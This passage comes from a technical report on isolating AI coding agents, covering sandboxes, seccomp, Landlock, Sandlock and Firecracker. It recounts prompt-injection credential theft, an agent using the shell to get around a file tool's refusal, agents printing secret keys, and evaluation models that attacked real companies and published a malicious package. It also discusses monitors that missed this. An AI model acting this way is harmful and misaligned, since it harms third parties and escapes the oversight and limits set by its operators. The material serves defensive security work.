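To stop the theft reliably, the employee or an administrator would have had to hide the credentials folder from commands and set the proxy to block unknown domains without prompting the user. They would also have needed to add a rule for Claude's built-in file-reading tool, which the sandbox does not cover. In Cowork, the theft would have failed at the first step unless the user had mounted the credentials folder.

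After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, and the team then added a distinctive piece of text to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### An allowlist entry grants everything the destination can do

Cowork's virtual machine has an allowlist of network destinations. The list has to include Anthropic's own service, api.anthropic.com, because Cowork cannot work without the model. An outsider reported a way to abuse that entry. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy let the traffic through because its destination was on the allowlist.

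All the barriers had worked, but the allowlist permitted contact with the service, which accepts uploads to any customer's account, so files could be sent to a stranger's account. Anthropic's engineers had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. Anthropic now treats each entry as permission to use every function the destination offers.

The same reasoning applies to almost any useful destination. A company that allows a code-hosting site so that agents can download libraries also allows uploads to anyone's repository there, if the agent has a key that the site accepts. The attacker can supply that key, as in Cowork's case, so hiding the user's credentials does not prevent such uploads. OpenAI's network controls made a similar exception for its package server, which could do far more than deliver packages.

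Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects requests to Anthropic's service. It passes only requests that carry the session's own token and rejects any other key. Anthropic put the proxy there because a request's origin can be identified only inside the virtual machine, and its servers cannot tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. Code that gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy, but it would still be confined to the virtual machine.

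Claude Code's proxy uses a coarser check, which by default looks only at the requested server's name and does not decrypt traffic. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise its destination and reach servers not on the list. It recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic where the risk justifies one.

A newer feature of auto mode limits each grant of network access to a single command. Claude lists the servers the command needs, the reviewing model evaluates them together with the command, and the permission ends when the command finishes. While it runs, the command can still use everything those servers offer.

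### The virtual machine also kept out the customer's security software

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to monitor which programs run and what they do, and to alert the security team to suspicious activity. Corporate customers who evaluated Cowork asked why their EDR could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. The isolation that confines Claude to the virtual machine also blocks the EDR, so the whole machine appears to the EDR as a single process.

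Anthropic instead lets administrators export Cowork's event logs and read them afterwards, but concedes that this "is not the same as live monitoring". A security team can't use the logs to stop a process while it runs. Cowork, the strongest of the three designs, does worse here than Claude Code, whose commands run as ordinary processes on the computer, where the company's software can observe them. Anthropic advises other developers to raise this with customers early.

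### The defaults in four coding agents

Codex is stricter by default because it sandboxes commands on a user's machine. Users can turn this local sandbox off with a single option, but OpenAI doesn't give its own staff that option and permits them only the read-only and workspace modes. In the cloud version, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, setup scripts can use the secrets a user has configured, and OpenAI removes those secrets before the agent starts work. Codex can also export a record of its actions, but this is off by default.

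Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it, so the 84% reduction in prompts can't be assumed for a fresh installation. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment. In an independent test, *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a kernel-enforced sandbox in Codex's default mode and an approval prompt in Claude Code's, consistent with both companies' documentation.

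| Agent | Date of evidence | Sandbox on by default? | What limits the agent at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | October 2026 | No | Approval prompts |
| Codex, on the user's machine | June 2026, with a test in October | Yes | Writes only to the workspace; no network for commands |
| Gemini CLI | October 2026 | Unconfirmed | A sandbox is available; the file tool refuses writes outside the workspace |
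| Cursor | 2026 | Unconfirmed | A sandbox is available |

Li and colleagues list a sandbox for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, and Cornelißen lists one for Cursor, but these entries don't establish whether it is on by default. A company that installs either product should test the default, for example by having the agent try to create a harmless file outside the project folder. Defaults change between versions, so the test is worth repeating after an update.

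### What *Ring-0 by Default* measured

Ring 0 is the processor's most privileged mode, in which an operating system's kernel runs. The paper argues that coding agents have taken over many of an operating system's jobs, such as starting processes and managing files, but lack its internal protections. Everything the model outputs has the same authority, whether it follows the user's request or a line in a downloaded file.

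Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, in fresh containers with no internet access. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls instead of a model, to test whether the harness itself would block an action. In others, a model, gpt-6.1-sol, decided what to do, and the researchers repeated each of these tests five times.

The clearest result is that an agent can get around a check that covers only one tool. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the workspace, even in bypass mode, which skips permission checks, but its shell tool had no such rule. With the real model in control, the agent wrote the forbidden file through the shell in all five runs. In four of them, it had first tried the file tool and been refused. Nobody had attacked the agent, which was using another tool to complete its assignment. In bypass mode, the shell reached the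 forbidden path in all three products.

In all 45 runs, sub-agents, which an agent starts to work on parts of a task, had the same permission to write outside the workspace as the agent that started them. Handing an untrusted document to a sub-agent therefore adds no protection unless someone restricts the sub-agent separately.

In all three products, a process could also read the environment variables of another process under the same account, including API keys. When the researchers asked the agent to read such a secret, Codex printed it in all five runs, Claude Code printed it in four of five, and Gemini CLI masked it each time. The researchers attribute this difference to the model's behaviour, since no harness blocked the access. Two tasks that run under one account can therefore read each other's keys even if they never use the same file.

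Other findings affect whether an operator can detect and stop a breach. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex could rewrite the transcript of their own session. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all accepted a forged entry when they resumed a saved session, and passed it to the model as if the user had typed it. Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success while the process kept running. Codex stopped its task properly, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. An operator can make sure a task has ended by stopping the container or virtual machine it runs in.

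The researchers also tested the reviewing models that can replace the user in Claude Code and Codex. When a reviewer crashed or returned nonsense, both products safely blocked the action. But each reviewer judges text that the agent has written, and Codex's reviewer also reads the agent's justification. Li and colleagues did not try to fool the reviewers, so they have not shown that this design weakness can be exploited.

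The paper's title claims more than these tests can show about defaults. Several of the most striking results come from bypass mode, which a user has to choose. All the runs used one model and no human user. Five successes out of five are also compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. The finding about single-tool checks is better supported, because the scripted runs show it directly and it follows from how the products work. It is also the best argument for Codex's default, since a kernel sandbox applies to the shell and everything the shell starts.

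### Misconfigured evaluations reach three organisations

Anthropic's own tests of its models had a more basic fault than any of these products. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations for signs of internet access. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports that in six runs, the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

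In each run, Claude had to find a piece of secret text on a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other. Claude could therefore reach the internet without escaping from the test environment.

In four of the runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to continue the attack. In the remaining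 run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the intrusions. In a letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, pointed out that the earliest of the three incidents had gone undetected for roughly three months. The office added that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

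In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found runs that its search had missed, including one from January that was a fourth incident. In July, it had argued that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It withdrew part of that explanation in a follow-up assessment in September, and now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

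Because of this bias, telling a model the truth about its surroundings may not be enough to make it behave, and a sandbox shouldn't rely on that alone. It would have been enough for some models, and Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. Mythos 5 is the reason to close the network as well. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

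Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When that configuration was wrong, no other defence was in place. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and some of its training, and moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. It also built a classifier that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

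In the September assessment, Anthropic tested its monitors on the old transcripts. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A different set of monitors, which read the model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led them, like the model, to classify the environment as simulated. As in OpenAI's similar test, the company already knew what to look for, so the success is weaker evidence than the failure. The failure suggests that a monitor should also assess the network traffic without the model's explanation.

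Anthropic now asks outside evaluators who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules that it says it also follows internally. By default, the sandbox should connect only to the model's own service, and the keys for that service should be kept outside the sandbox. Evaluators should verify this before every evaluation, and should first have the model try to get out, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model leaves the agreed scope.

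Evaluators should also confirm that each task has a solution, since some of the ExploitGym tasks had none. Finally, they should tell the model in the prompt not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is no internet. The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, whereas a model that was told there is no internet has a reason to treat real companies as simulated.

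## Sandlock: filtering an agent's system calls on Linux

An instruction not to use the internet works only if the model follows it. On Linux, the kernel can refuse the system call that would open the connection, no matter which program makes it. Two Linux features let users set such limits without administrator rights. Seccomp filters system calls, and Landlock restricts access to files and network ports. Sandlock, an open-source sandbox for coding agents that appeared in 2026, combines the two and adds a supervising process for decisions that neither can make.

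### How a seccomp filter works

Every Linux system call has a number. On an ordinary Intel or AMD machine, call 59 starts a program, and call 101, `ptrace`, lets one process inspect and control another. To make a call, a program puts the number and up to six arguments into registers, the small storage slots inside the processor, and hands control to the kernel.

Before the kernel acts on the call, it runs the seccomp filter, a program of at most 4,096 instructions. According to the Linux manual page *seccomp(2)*, the filter receives the call's number, its raw arguments, the type of processor and the address of the instruction that made the call. It keeps no memory of earlier calls. Depending on what the filter returns, the kernel carries out the call (with or without a log entry), returns an error to the program, kills the program, or suspends the call and notifies another process. If the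 filter returns an error for call 101, `ptrace`, a test suite cannot use that call to read secrets out of another process, but the rest of the tests can continue.

A process cannot remove a filter it has installed. Its children inherit the filter, and the filter stays in force if the process replaces itself with another program. A process may add a second filter if the first allows it, but the kernel then runs both and applies the stricter result. If a harness installs a filter before starting the shell, the filter therefore also restricts the test runner and everything the tests start. A hijacked agent can still write and run a new program, but the filter applies to that program too.

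An ordinary user could also misuse a permanent filter by starting a privileged program under one that falsely reports success when the program tries to give up its administrator rights. To prevent this, the kernel accepts a filter from an ordinary process only after that process has permanently given up the ability to gain privileges by starting other programs. As a side effect, `sudo` stops working inside the sandbox.

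### Why a filter cannot check a file name or host name

When a program calls `openat` to open a file, the file name is too long to fit in a register, so the register holds a pointer, the memory address where the name begins. The filter receives this address but can't read what is stored there. It can let a program open any file or none, but it can't allow the project folder and refuse `~/.aws`. The destination of a `connect` call is also stored in memory, and reading it would reveal only an IP address, because the program has already looked up the host name.

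The kernel's developers chose this limit deliberately. If the filter could read the name, it might approve a program's request to open a harmless file. Another part of the same program could then overwrite the name with that of a secret file before the kernel read it again to open the file. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. It can't happen with the raw arguments, because the rest of the program can't change them once the call has begun.

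The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". It describes filtering as a way to reduce how much of the kernel a program can reach, and says sandbox developers should combine it with other mechanisms.

### Landlock, seccomp and a supervisor

Landlock fills the gap for files. In *Landlock*, its author Salaün (2024) explains that only the administrator can use many of Linux's traditional access controls. Administrators write the rules separately from any particular run of a program, so the rules tend to be too broad. Landlock lets an ordinary program restrict itself to what it expects to need. The example in the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page lets a program read files under `/usr` and connect to port 443, which secure websites use. The same rules apply to every child process the program starts.

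The kernel checks Landlock's rules after it has found the file, so swapping the name can no longer change which file is accessed. However, the network rules apply only to TCP connections and can restrict port numbers but not hosts.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox designed for coding agents, which run many short commands on a developer's own machine. The sandbox assigns each decision to the earliest mechanism that can make it safely. Landlock enforces fixed rules on files and ports, and a seccomp filter refuses calls that are never allowed. When a decision depends on a value known only at run time, such as a network address, the filter notifies a supervisor process outside the sandbox, which examines the request. If no mechanism can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the operation.

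Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later, partly because that version lets Landlock stop a process from sending signals to programs outside the sandbox, such as the developer's editor. Sandlock doesn't start on an older kernel, so it fails closed by default, unlike Claude Code's sandbox.

The supervisor is the most questionable part of the design. According to the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)*, notification "must not be used to make security policy decisions". A supervisor can read the file name or destination from the program's memory. But if it then lets the call continue, the kernel reads that memory again, and the contents may have changed in the meantime. Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk added the warning after Jann Horn of Google reported this race.

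### Three requests traced through Sandlock

Suppose an agent runs a command that opens `~/.aws/credentials`, the kind of file that Anthropic's phishing exercise targeted. The seccomp filter allows `openat` because almost every program needs it. The kernel finds the file, but no Landlock rule grants access to it, so the command gets an error. The supervisor isn't involved in this basic configuration, and the manual's warning doesn't apply.

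Next, the agent installs a Python package, and the installer connects to PyPI. The policy lists the host by name, and Sandlock allows only the address it looked up for that name when the sandbox started. When the installer calls `connect`, the filter triggers a notification and the kernel suspends the installer. The supervisor copies the destination address out of the installer's memory and checks the copy. It then makes the connection itself, using the address in that copy and a duplicate of the installer's socket (the program's end of a network connection).

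The kernel never goes back to the installer's memory, so swapping that memory's contents can't change the call. The manual recommends using notification this way, with the supervisor carrying out a call on another process's behalf. The weakness is that the supervisor runs outside the sandbox, so Landlock doesn't restrict it, and an error in its code could open a connection that the policy forbids. If the policy restricts only TCP ports, Landlock can enforce it without the supervisor.

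One network address can serve many websites, so Sandlock can also pass web traffic through a local proxy that checks each request's host name, path and method (the method distinguishes reading from uploading). Nearly all web traffic is encrypted, and the proxy can check encrypted traffic only if users turn this feature on and the program trusts the sandbox's certificate. The theft through Cowork went to a permitted host, so a proxy rule would have stopped it only by blocking all file uploads.

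The third request is to start a program. The supervisor cannot do this on the agent's behalf, so the kernel has to continue the call and read its arguments again. Before the supervisor reads the arguments, Sandlock freezes every thread and process that could change them. If the machine's settings forbid freezing, Sandlock blocks the request.

This care seems justified. Jarkko Sakkinen, a Linux kernel developer, writes that he worries about how fast hostile agents react rather than how clever they are, and concludes that "races cannot exist."

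While the call is on hold, the supervisor passes the program's arguments to a function that the harness's developer has written. The function can allow the program, refuse it, flag it, or tighten the limits for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng don't count refusing programs by name as protection, because hostile code can rename `curl` or do the same job itself. They suggest using the function to detect when a task enters a new phase. When `pytest` starts, for example, the function can withdraw the network access that the installation needed. But packages can run their own code during installation, while the network is still open.

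### A policy for a Python test suite

Take a project whose tests need a few packages from PyPI and start a small database on the same machine. A harness could give Sandlock a policy like this one:

| What the policy allows | Enforced by | What breaks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading `/usr`, `/lib` and the project's Python environment | Landlock | Python cannot load its libraries |
| Reading and writing the project folder | Landlock | `pytest` cannot read the tests or save its cache |
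| Writing to `/tmp` and `/dev/null` | Landlock | Compilers and tests that need temporary files |
| Connecting to PyPI, until the tests start | Supervisor | Installation of packages |
| Listening on one local port and connecting to it | Supervisor | Tests that use the database |
| Up to 50 processes | Supervisor | Tests that run in parallel |

Sandlock blocks access to the rest of the home directory and to every other network destination. The seccomp filter blocks system calls that no test suite should need, such as those that mount a disk, load code into the kernel or restart the machine.

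The policy does not cover environment variables. Neither Landlock nor a seccomp filter can hide a key that is already in a process's own memory, so the harness has to clear any variables that contain keys before it starts the command.

If the policy leaves out a folder that a program needs, the folder's name usually appears in the error message. Wang and Zheng ran unmodified `python3`, `make`, `node` and `pytest` after granting each program access to its temporary folders, but they haven't yet tested a wide range of tools.

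If someone also limits the agent to a short list of system calls, the resulting errors are harder to trace. Programs usually make system calls through the C library, which may use a different call from the one its function is named after. For example, glibc, the usual C library on Linux, has opened files with `openat` instead of `open` since version 2.26. If the list contained `open` but not `openat`, Python would fail before the first test.

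Other omissions can stay hidden for months because only a rarely used part of a program needs the missing call. When the filter refuses the call, the program receives an ordinary error, so a test may fail as if the project had a bug. An agent asked to fix that test could then change correct code. Developers can avoid guessing which calls to allow by first running the test suite with a filter that logs calls instead of refusing them, then building the list from the log, though it will include only the calls made during that run.

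The memory limit can also stop a program that uses much less memory than the limit allows. Sandlock adds up the address space that a program requests, not the memory it uses, and ends the program if the total is too high, and some programs request far more than they ever use.

### Allowed calls, refused calls and Docker's default

Sandlock's filter blocks a list of system calls and allows the rest. The Linux manual strongly recommends allowing only listed calls instead. A blocklist has to be updated whenever the kernel gains a dangerous new call, and it can also miss a different form of a call it was meant to block. On Intel and AMD processors, for example, programs can use a second set of numbers for the same calls, which lets them bypass a blocklist that omits those numbers.

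Docker, the best-known program for running containers, uses an allowlist. Docker says its default profile blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls, including those that mount disks or load kernel modules. The profile also blocks `io_uring`, a fast interface for reading and writing data, because attackers could use flaws in it to break out of containers. Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 6* describes a 2022 kernel flaw that attackers exploited through the `unshare` call. Docker's default profile blocks that call, so the exploit would have failed in a container using the profile.

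An allowlist also needs maintenance, because a permitted call can turn out to be dangerous. Docker allows `socket` because every networked program needs it. But in 2026 a flaw in the kernel's cryptography let a process in a container gain privileges through one kind of socket. Docker's filter now blocks that kind, which it can identify because `socket` receives the kind as a number in a register. On some processor types, programs can also create sockets through an older call, `socketcall`, which keeps the kind in memory. The filter can't read it there, so Docker blocks `socketcall` altogether.

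Docker describes its profile as "moderately protective" and advises users not to change it. The profile has to suit almost any program, so it allows over 250 system calls. Someone who knows that a container will only run one database could allow far fewer.

Nobody knows which program a coding agent will run next, so an allowlist for the whole session would have to be nearly as long as Docker's. Wang and Zheng's choice of a denylist is therefore understandable, especially as Landlock already denies file access by default. The denylist's weakness is that it allows any new system call until someone adds that call to the list. A harness could add an allowlist like Docker's on top, because the kernel applies every filter on a process.

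### What finer filters gain

*SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a closer-fitting filter helps. Its system changes the filter as a program moves between phases. The paper tests this on nine server programs, including the web server Nginx and the databases Redis and PostgreSQL, and divides each run into the phases of starting up, waiting for connections, serving requests and shutting down.

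For each server, the developer names the functions that mark the start of a new phase. During a test run, SysComb records the system calls each phase needs. It then uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small, checked programs into the kernel. One such program detects when the server reaches a marked function and switches to the filter for the next phase, without any change to the server's own code.

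In one mode, SysComb can only tighten the filter, as with seccomp. Compared with a single filter for the whole run, this reduced the number of allowed calls by 21% while the programs served requests and by 76% while they shut down. In the other mode, each phase has its own minimal filter, even if a later phase needs calls that an earlier one did not. This removed 35% of the calls at startup, but the reduction while the programs served requests was still only 22%. The serving phase matters most because attacks on a server usually arrive then.

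Rossi and colleagues then examined 45 published kernel flaws that attackers exploit through particular system calls. For 17 of them, the filter for serving requests protected more of the nine programs than a single filter did. Often the gain was small. For a 2022 flaw in `sendto`, which sends data over the network, the number of protected programs rose from zero to three. The single filter already protected all nine programs from another 13 flaws. Neither filter protected any program from a 2013 flaw in `write`, because all nine need that call.

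Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from fitting a filter to the program, and changing the filter during the run adds a moderate amount. Even that moderate gain may be hard to get for coding agents, because an agent may run a compiler one minute and a browser the next, while a server does the same few things all day. SysComb cannot directly follow programs written in Python or JavaScript, because its markers attach to compiled code. Loading it also requires administrator rights, which Sandlock does not need. The test suites that produced the filters covered 79% of the programs' code on average, so the filters would omit calls that only the other 21% needs.

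### Start-up time and overhead

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock's speed on one machine with a six-core AMD processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. They timed `/bin/echo`, a program that prints a line and exits, and took the median of 20 runs. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, for a total of about 6. Docker, running with administrator rights, took 44 times as long.

| Sandbox | Start-up time | Basis |
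|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | about 6 ms | Measured |
| Docker with administrator rights | about 260 ms | Measured, as 44 times Sandlock |
| Docker without administrator rights | about 300 ms | Stated without a test |
| gVisor | about 200 ms | Stated without a test |
| bubblewrap or firejail | about 30 ms | Stated without a test |

If an agent runs 30 commands a minute, each in a new sandbox, it would spend about eight seconds of each minute waiting for Docker to start, compared with a fifth of a second for Sandlock. A harness can avoid most of Docker's delay by running the whole task in one container, which takes 260 milliseconds to start. Sandlock's quick start is mainly useful because it lets a harness give each command its own policy with little delay, for example by allowing network access for the installer but not for the tests. If the estimate of 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap is right,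 Claude Code's users on Linux would hardly notice Sandlock's faster start.

Once a program is running, the slowdown from Sandlock depends on how often the program needs the supervisor. Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Under Docker, it reached about 76% of its normal speed. This test used only Sandlock's fixed rules, so the kernel handled almost everything without the supervisor.

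When the supervisor checks every message, a short exchange between two programs takes 55 microseconds instead of 20, while Docker adds no measurable delay. Wang and Zheng note that the added time is trivial compared with a request to a language model, which takes at least 100 milliseconds. The delay may matter more for work with many small files. In Rossi and colleagues' tests on another machine, a very simple system call took 0.17 microseconds without a filter, 0.22 with one, and 5.2 when seccomp had to notify a supervisor.

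Sandlock relies heavily on such notifications in a mode that captures an agent's file changes in a separate layer, where the user or harness can inspect them before deciding whether to keep them. In this mode the supervisor handles every file a program opens. At 5 microseconds each, 100,000 openings would add half a second, plus the time for the supervisor's own work. Wang and Zheng give no timings for this mode.

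Sandlock also passed all ten of the paper's tests of policy enforcement. For example, it blocked a read of a file outside the permitted folders and a connection to an unlisted host. These tests used ordinary requests, and the paper reports no attempt to break out of the sandbox. Until somebody outside the project has attacked Sandlock, the evidence for its security will be weaker than that for its speed.

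### Permitted calls and the shared kernel

A filter cannot distinguish harmful from harmless uses of a permitted call, so it would not have saved `.env.old` in Qu and colleagues' tidying scenario. Sandlock's mode for reviewing changes could have saved the file if someone had noticed the deletion before accepting the changes. That mode cannot retrieve data already sent over the network.

Seccomp also leaves no record of the calls it allows, because the kernel does not let users turn on seccomp logging for them. Detecting suspicious patterns among those calls requires a monitoring tool such as Falco.

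Programs in a Sandlock sandbox share a kernel with the rest of the machine. A filter reduces the number of ways to attack that kernel, but programs can still exploit a flaw in `write` or `openat`. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats Sandlock is meant to withstand, and they recommend microVMs for running hostile code from several customers on one machine. Sandlock would therefore have been the wrong tool for OpenAI's hacking evaluations, where agents used a published kernel flaw to take over a machine. It is better suited to a developer's laptop, where the likelier dangers are a careless command or a planted instruction to hand over the SSH keys.

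Sakkinen recommends two layers of isolation for coding agents. The inner one is a fine-grained sandbox, mainly to protect the files in the home directory. The outer one is a container with a disposable file system, preferably under gVisor, because he expects that an agent left running long enough will damage the system it runs on.

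## Firecracker: what a separate kernel for each task costs

A sandbox that runs every task on the host's kernel is secure only if that kernel has no flaw an agent can reach. Firecracker, an open-source program from Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs each task in a microVM with its own kernel. AWS built it for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs ("functions") on demand, and has used it there since 2018. OpenAI required microVMs in its research environment after the July incident. Commercial agent sandboxes such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox run on Firecracker, according to *SideKernel* (2026), a paper about a microVM sandbox for Macs.

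Lambda originally ran each customer's functions in containers, inside a virtual machine that belonged to that customer. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains that AWS was dissatisfied because making containers safer means blocking more system calls, and customers' programs can need almost any of them. A typical Ubuntu installation uses 224 system calls. A program that has its own kernel can make all of its system calls to that kernel instead of the host's.

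### What happens to a system call in a microVM

Suppose the failing test now runs in a microVM and calls `openat` to read a file. The microVM's own kernel, called the guest kernel, handles the call by looking for the file on a virtual disk. It queues a request for blocks by number and signals the disk. The processor then switches from the guest to KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that manages virtual machines. KVM notifies the Firecracker process, which reads those blocks from an ordinary file on the host and copies them into the guest's memory.

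The host therefore receives a request for blocks, not a file name or an `openat` call. An attacker who exploits a flaw in `openat` gains control of the guest kernel, which AWS treats as untrusted. To reach another task, the attacker needs a second flaw, in KVM, Firecracker or the processor.

AWS kept Firecracker small to limit such flaws. It imitates a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller, while QEMU, the general-purpose program for the same job, imitates more than 40 devices. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code and QEMU has more than 1.4 million, though both also rely on KVM's 120,000 lines. AWS left out shared folders because they would expose the host's complicated file-system code to the guest. A coding agent's project therefore has to be put on a virtual disk, and the changes have to be copied back out.

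Each microVM has its own Firecracker process, which a wrapper called the jailer confines. The jailer removes the process's privileges, gives it a nearly empty file system and installs a seccomp filter that permits 24 system calls and a short list of device commands. Operators have to run the jailer themselves, and some don't. Tracekit Box, an open-source tool that gives each agent job a Firecracker microVM, does not use the jailer yet (Ghosh, 2026).

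### gVisor and Kata Containers

gVisor, which confines the code that Claude runs in claude.ai, also puts a second kernel between the task and the host, but that kernel is an ordinary program rather than a guest in a virtual machine. It therefore works on machines without hardware virtualisation. The drawback is that gVisor has to imitate Linux, and the imitation is slower and incomplete. Wang and Zheng mention trouble with build tools that depend on subtle details of system calls.

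Kata Containers starts a lightweight virtual machine for each container, so operators can keep their usual container software. It works with several virtual machine monitors (programs like QEMU and Firecracker that run virtual machines), so its speed and memory use depend on which one the operator picks.

| Sandbox | What answers the task's system calls | What an attacker needs to reach the host | Main drawback |
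|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | A kernel flaw or a configuration mistake | Weakest boundary |
| gVisor | A program that imitates Linux | A flaw in gVisor and usually one in the host's kernel | Slower calls; some software fails |
| Kata Containers | A guest kernel | A flaw in the guest kernel, then one in the virtual machine monitor, KVM or the processor | Needs hardware virtualisation |
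| Firecracker | A guest kernel | The same, with fewer devices to attack | Needs hardware virtualisation; few devices |

Firecracker's need for hardware virtualisation makes it harder to run on rented cloud servers, which are usually virtual machines already. The operator must either rent a whole physical machine or run the microVMs inside another virtual machine.

Any of these boundaries could fail. Models have escaped from misconfigured containers, and Trail of Bits' test casts doubt on off-the-shelf virtual machines too.

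### Start time, memory and density in 2020

Agache and colleagues report that a microVM starts running the customer's code in less than 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory, and that one host can start up to 150 microVMs a second. In their tests, the Firecracker process used about 3 MB beyond the memory assigned to the virtual machine, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. The 3 MB excludes the guest kernel, which uses the virtual machine's assigned memory.

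The short start depends on a stripped-down kernel. Ubuntu's kernel took 900 milliseconds longer, partly because it searched for old devices that Firecracker doesn't have. A network connection added about 20 milliseconds. Starting many machines at once added little delay. When the researchers booted 1,000 microVMs, 50 at a time, 99% of those they had configured in advance were up within 146 milliseconds.

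Firecracker's overhead was higher when programs inside it used the disk. It managed about 13,000 small reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, which would slow a build that opens thousands of files. Network traffic reached about 15 gigabits a second, compared with 44 on the host. AWS expected to improve both. These tests used version 0.20, whereas Tracekit Box runs version 1.17, so disk speed is worth measuring again before choosing Firecracker now.

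A Lambda function can be as small as 128 MB, so a server with a terabyte of memory has room for about 8,000 of them, far more than any deployment of coding agents puts on one server.

### Agents need memory in short bursts

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, recorded 144 runs of Claude Code on programming tasks, each in its own container. The median run took 8.1 minutes. Between commands, a container used about 185 MB of memory. When the agent ran a test suite or installed packages, memory use could jump to between 2 and 4 GB, often for only a second or two. The processor was mostly idle. A server with 128 GB holds 32 to 64 tasks if each one gets enough memory for its peak.

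Lighter work needs much less memory. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports a peak of about 200 MB for each sandbox, and 512 sandboxes together used 5% of one server's 2 TB. Those agents used the same small image for all kinds of tasks, while programming tasks often come with their own large images and test suites.

For a heavy coding task, Firecracker's overhead hardly matters. Its 5 MB is about 0.1% of the memory of a 4 GB agent, compared with 4% for a 128 MB function. The larger overhead is memory the agent has finished using. When a test suite ends in a container, the host can reuse the memory at once. In a microVM, the guest kernel marks the memory as free, but the host may keep it reserved for that microVM.

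*Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) modifies Linux and Firecracker so that the guest signals the host when a command has ended and its memory can be reclaimed. It also moves the harness's memory to disk while the harness waits for the model. Across six tasks, the two measures cut the host memory that agents held over time by 34% to 45%, depending on the harness, and lengthened the runs by 1% to 5%. The comparison used one recorded run for each task and harness, so these percentages are rough.

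Agache and colleagues advise public clouds whose customers share hosts to turn off swapping to disk and the merging of identical memory pages, because both can leak information between customers. They also turn off hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two programs at once. Operators who run only their own tasks may leave these features on to save resources.

### The image takes longer to start than the kernel

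A sandbox starts from an image, a packaged file system that includes the programming language and libraries the task needs. The images in Zheng and colleagues' study were mostly 3 to 4 GB, and the largest was 17.3 GB. Starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of each task's total time, even though no task had a separate kernel and the researchers excluded downloads. Most of the delay came from the container software adjusting file ownership throughout the image.

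Downloading the container image adds to this. In *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a container whose image was not yet on the machine took 17.4 seconds to become ready, 15 of them spent fetching and unpacking a single layer with three Python packages. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from an Amazon team, coincidentally reports the same median from much larger samples when the server had to fetch the image, and 4.1 seconds when it had a copy. Booting a Firecracker kernel would have added less than 1% to the 17.4 seconds.

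### Warm pools and snapshots

A warm pool is a stock of sandboxes that the operator starts in advance, each of which holds memory while it waits. Agache and colleagues calculate the pool's size by multiplying the request rate by the time each sandbox takes to start. At 20 requests a second, the pool needs about three sandboxes if each takes 125 milliseconds to start, and 348 if each takes 17.4 seconds.

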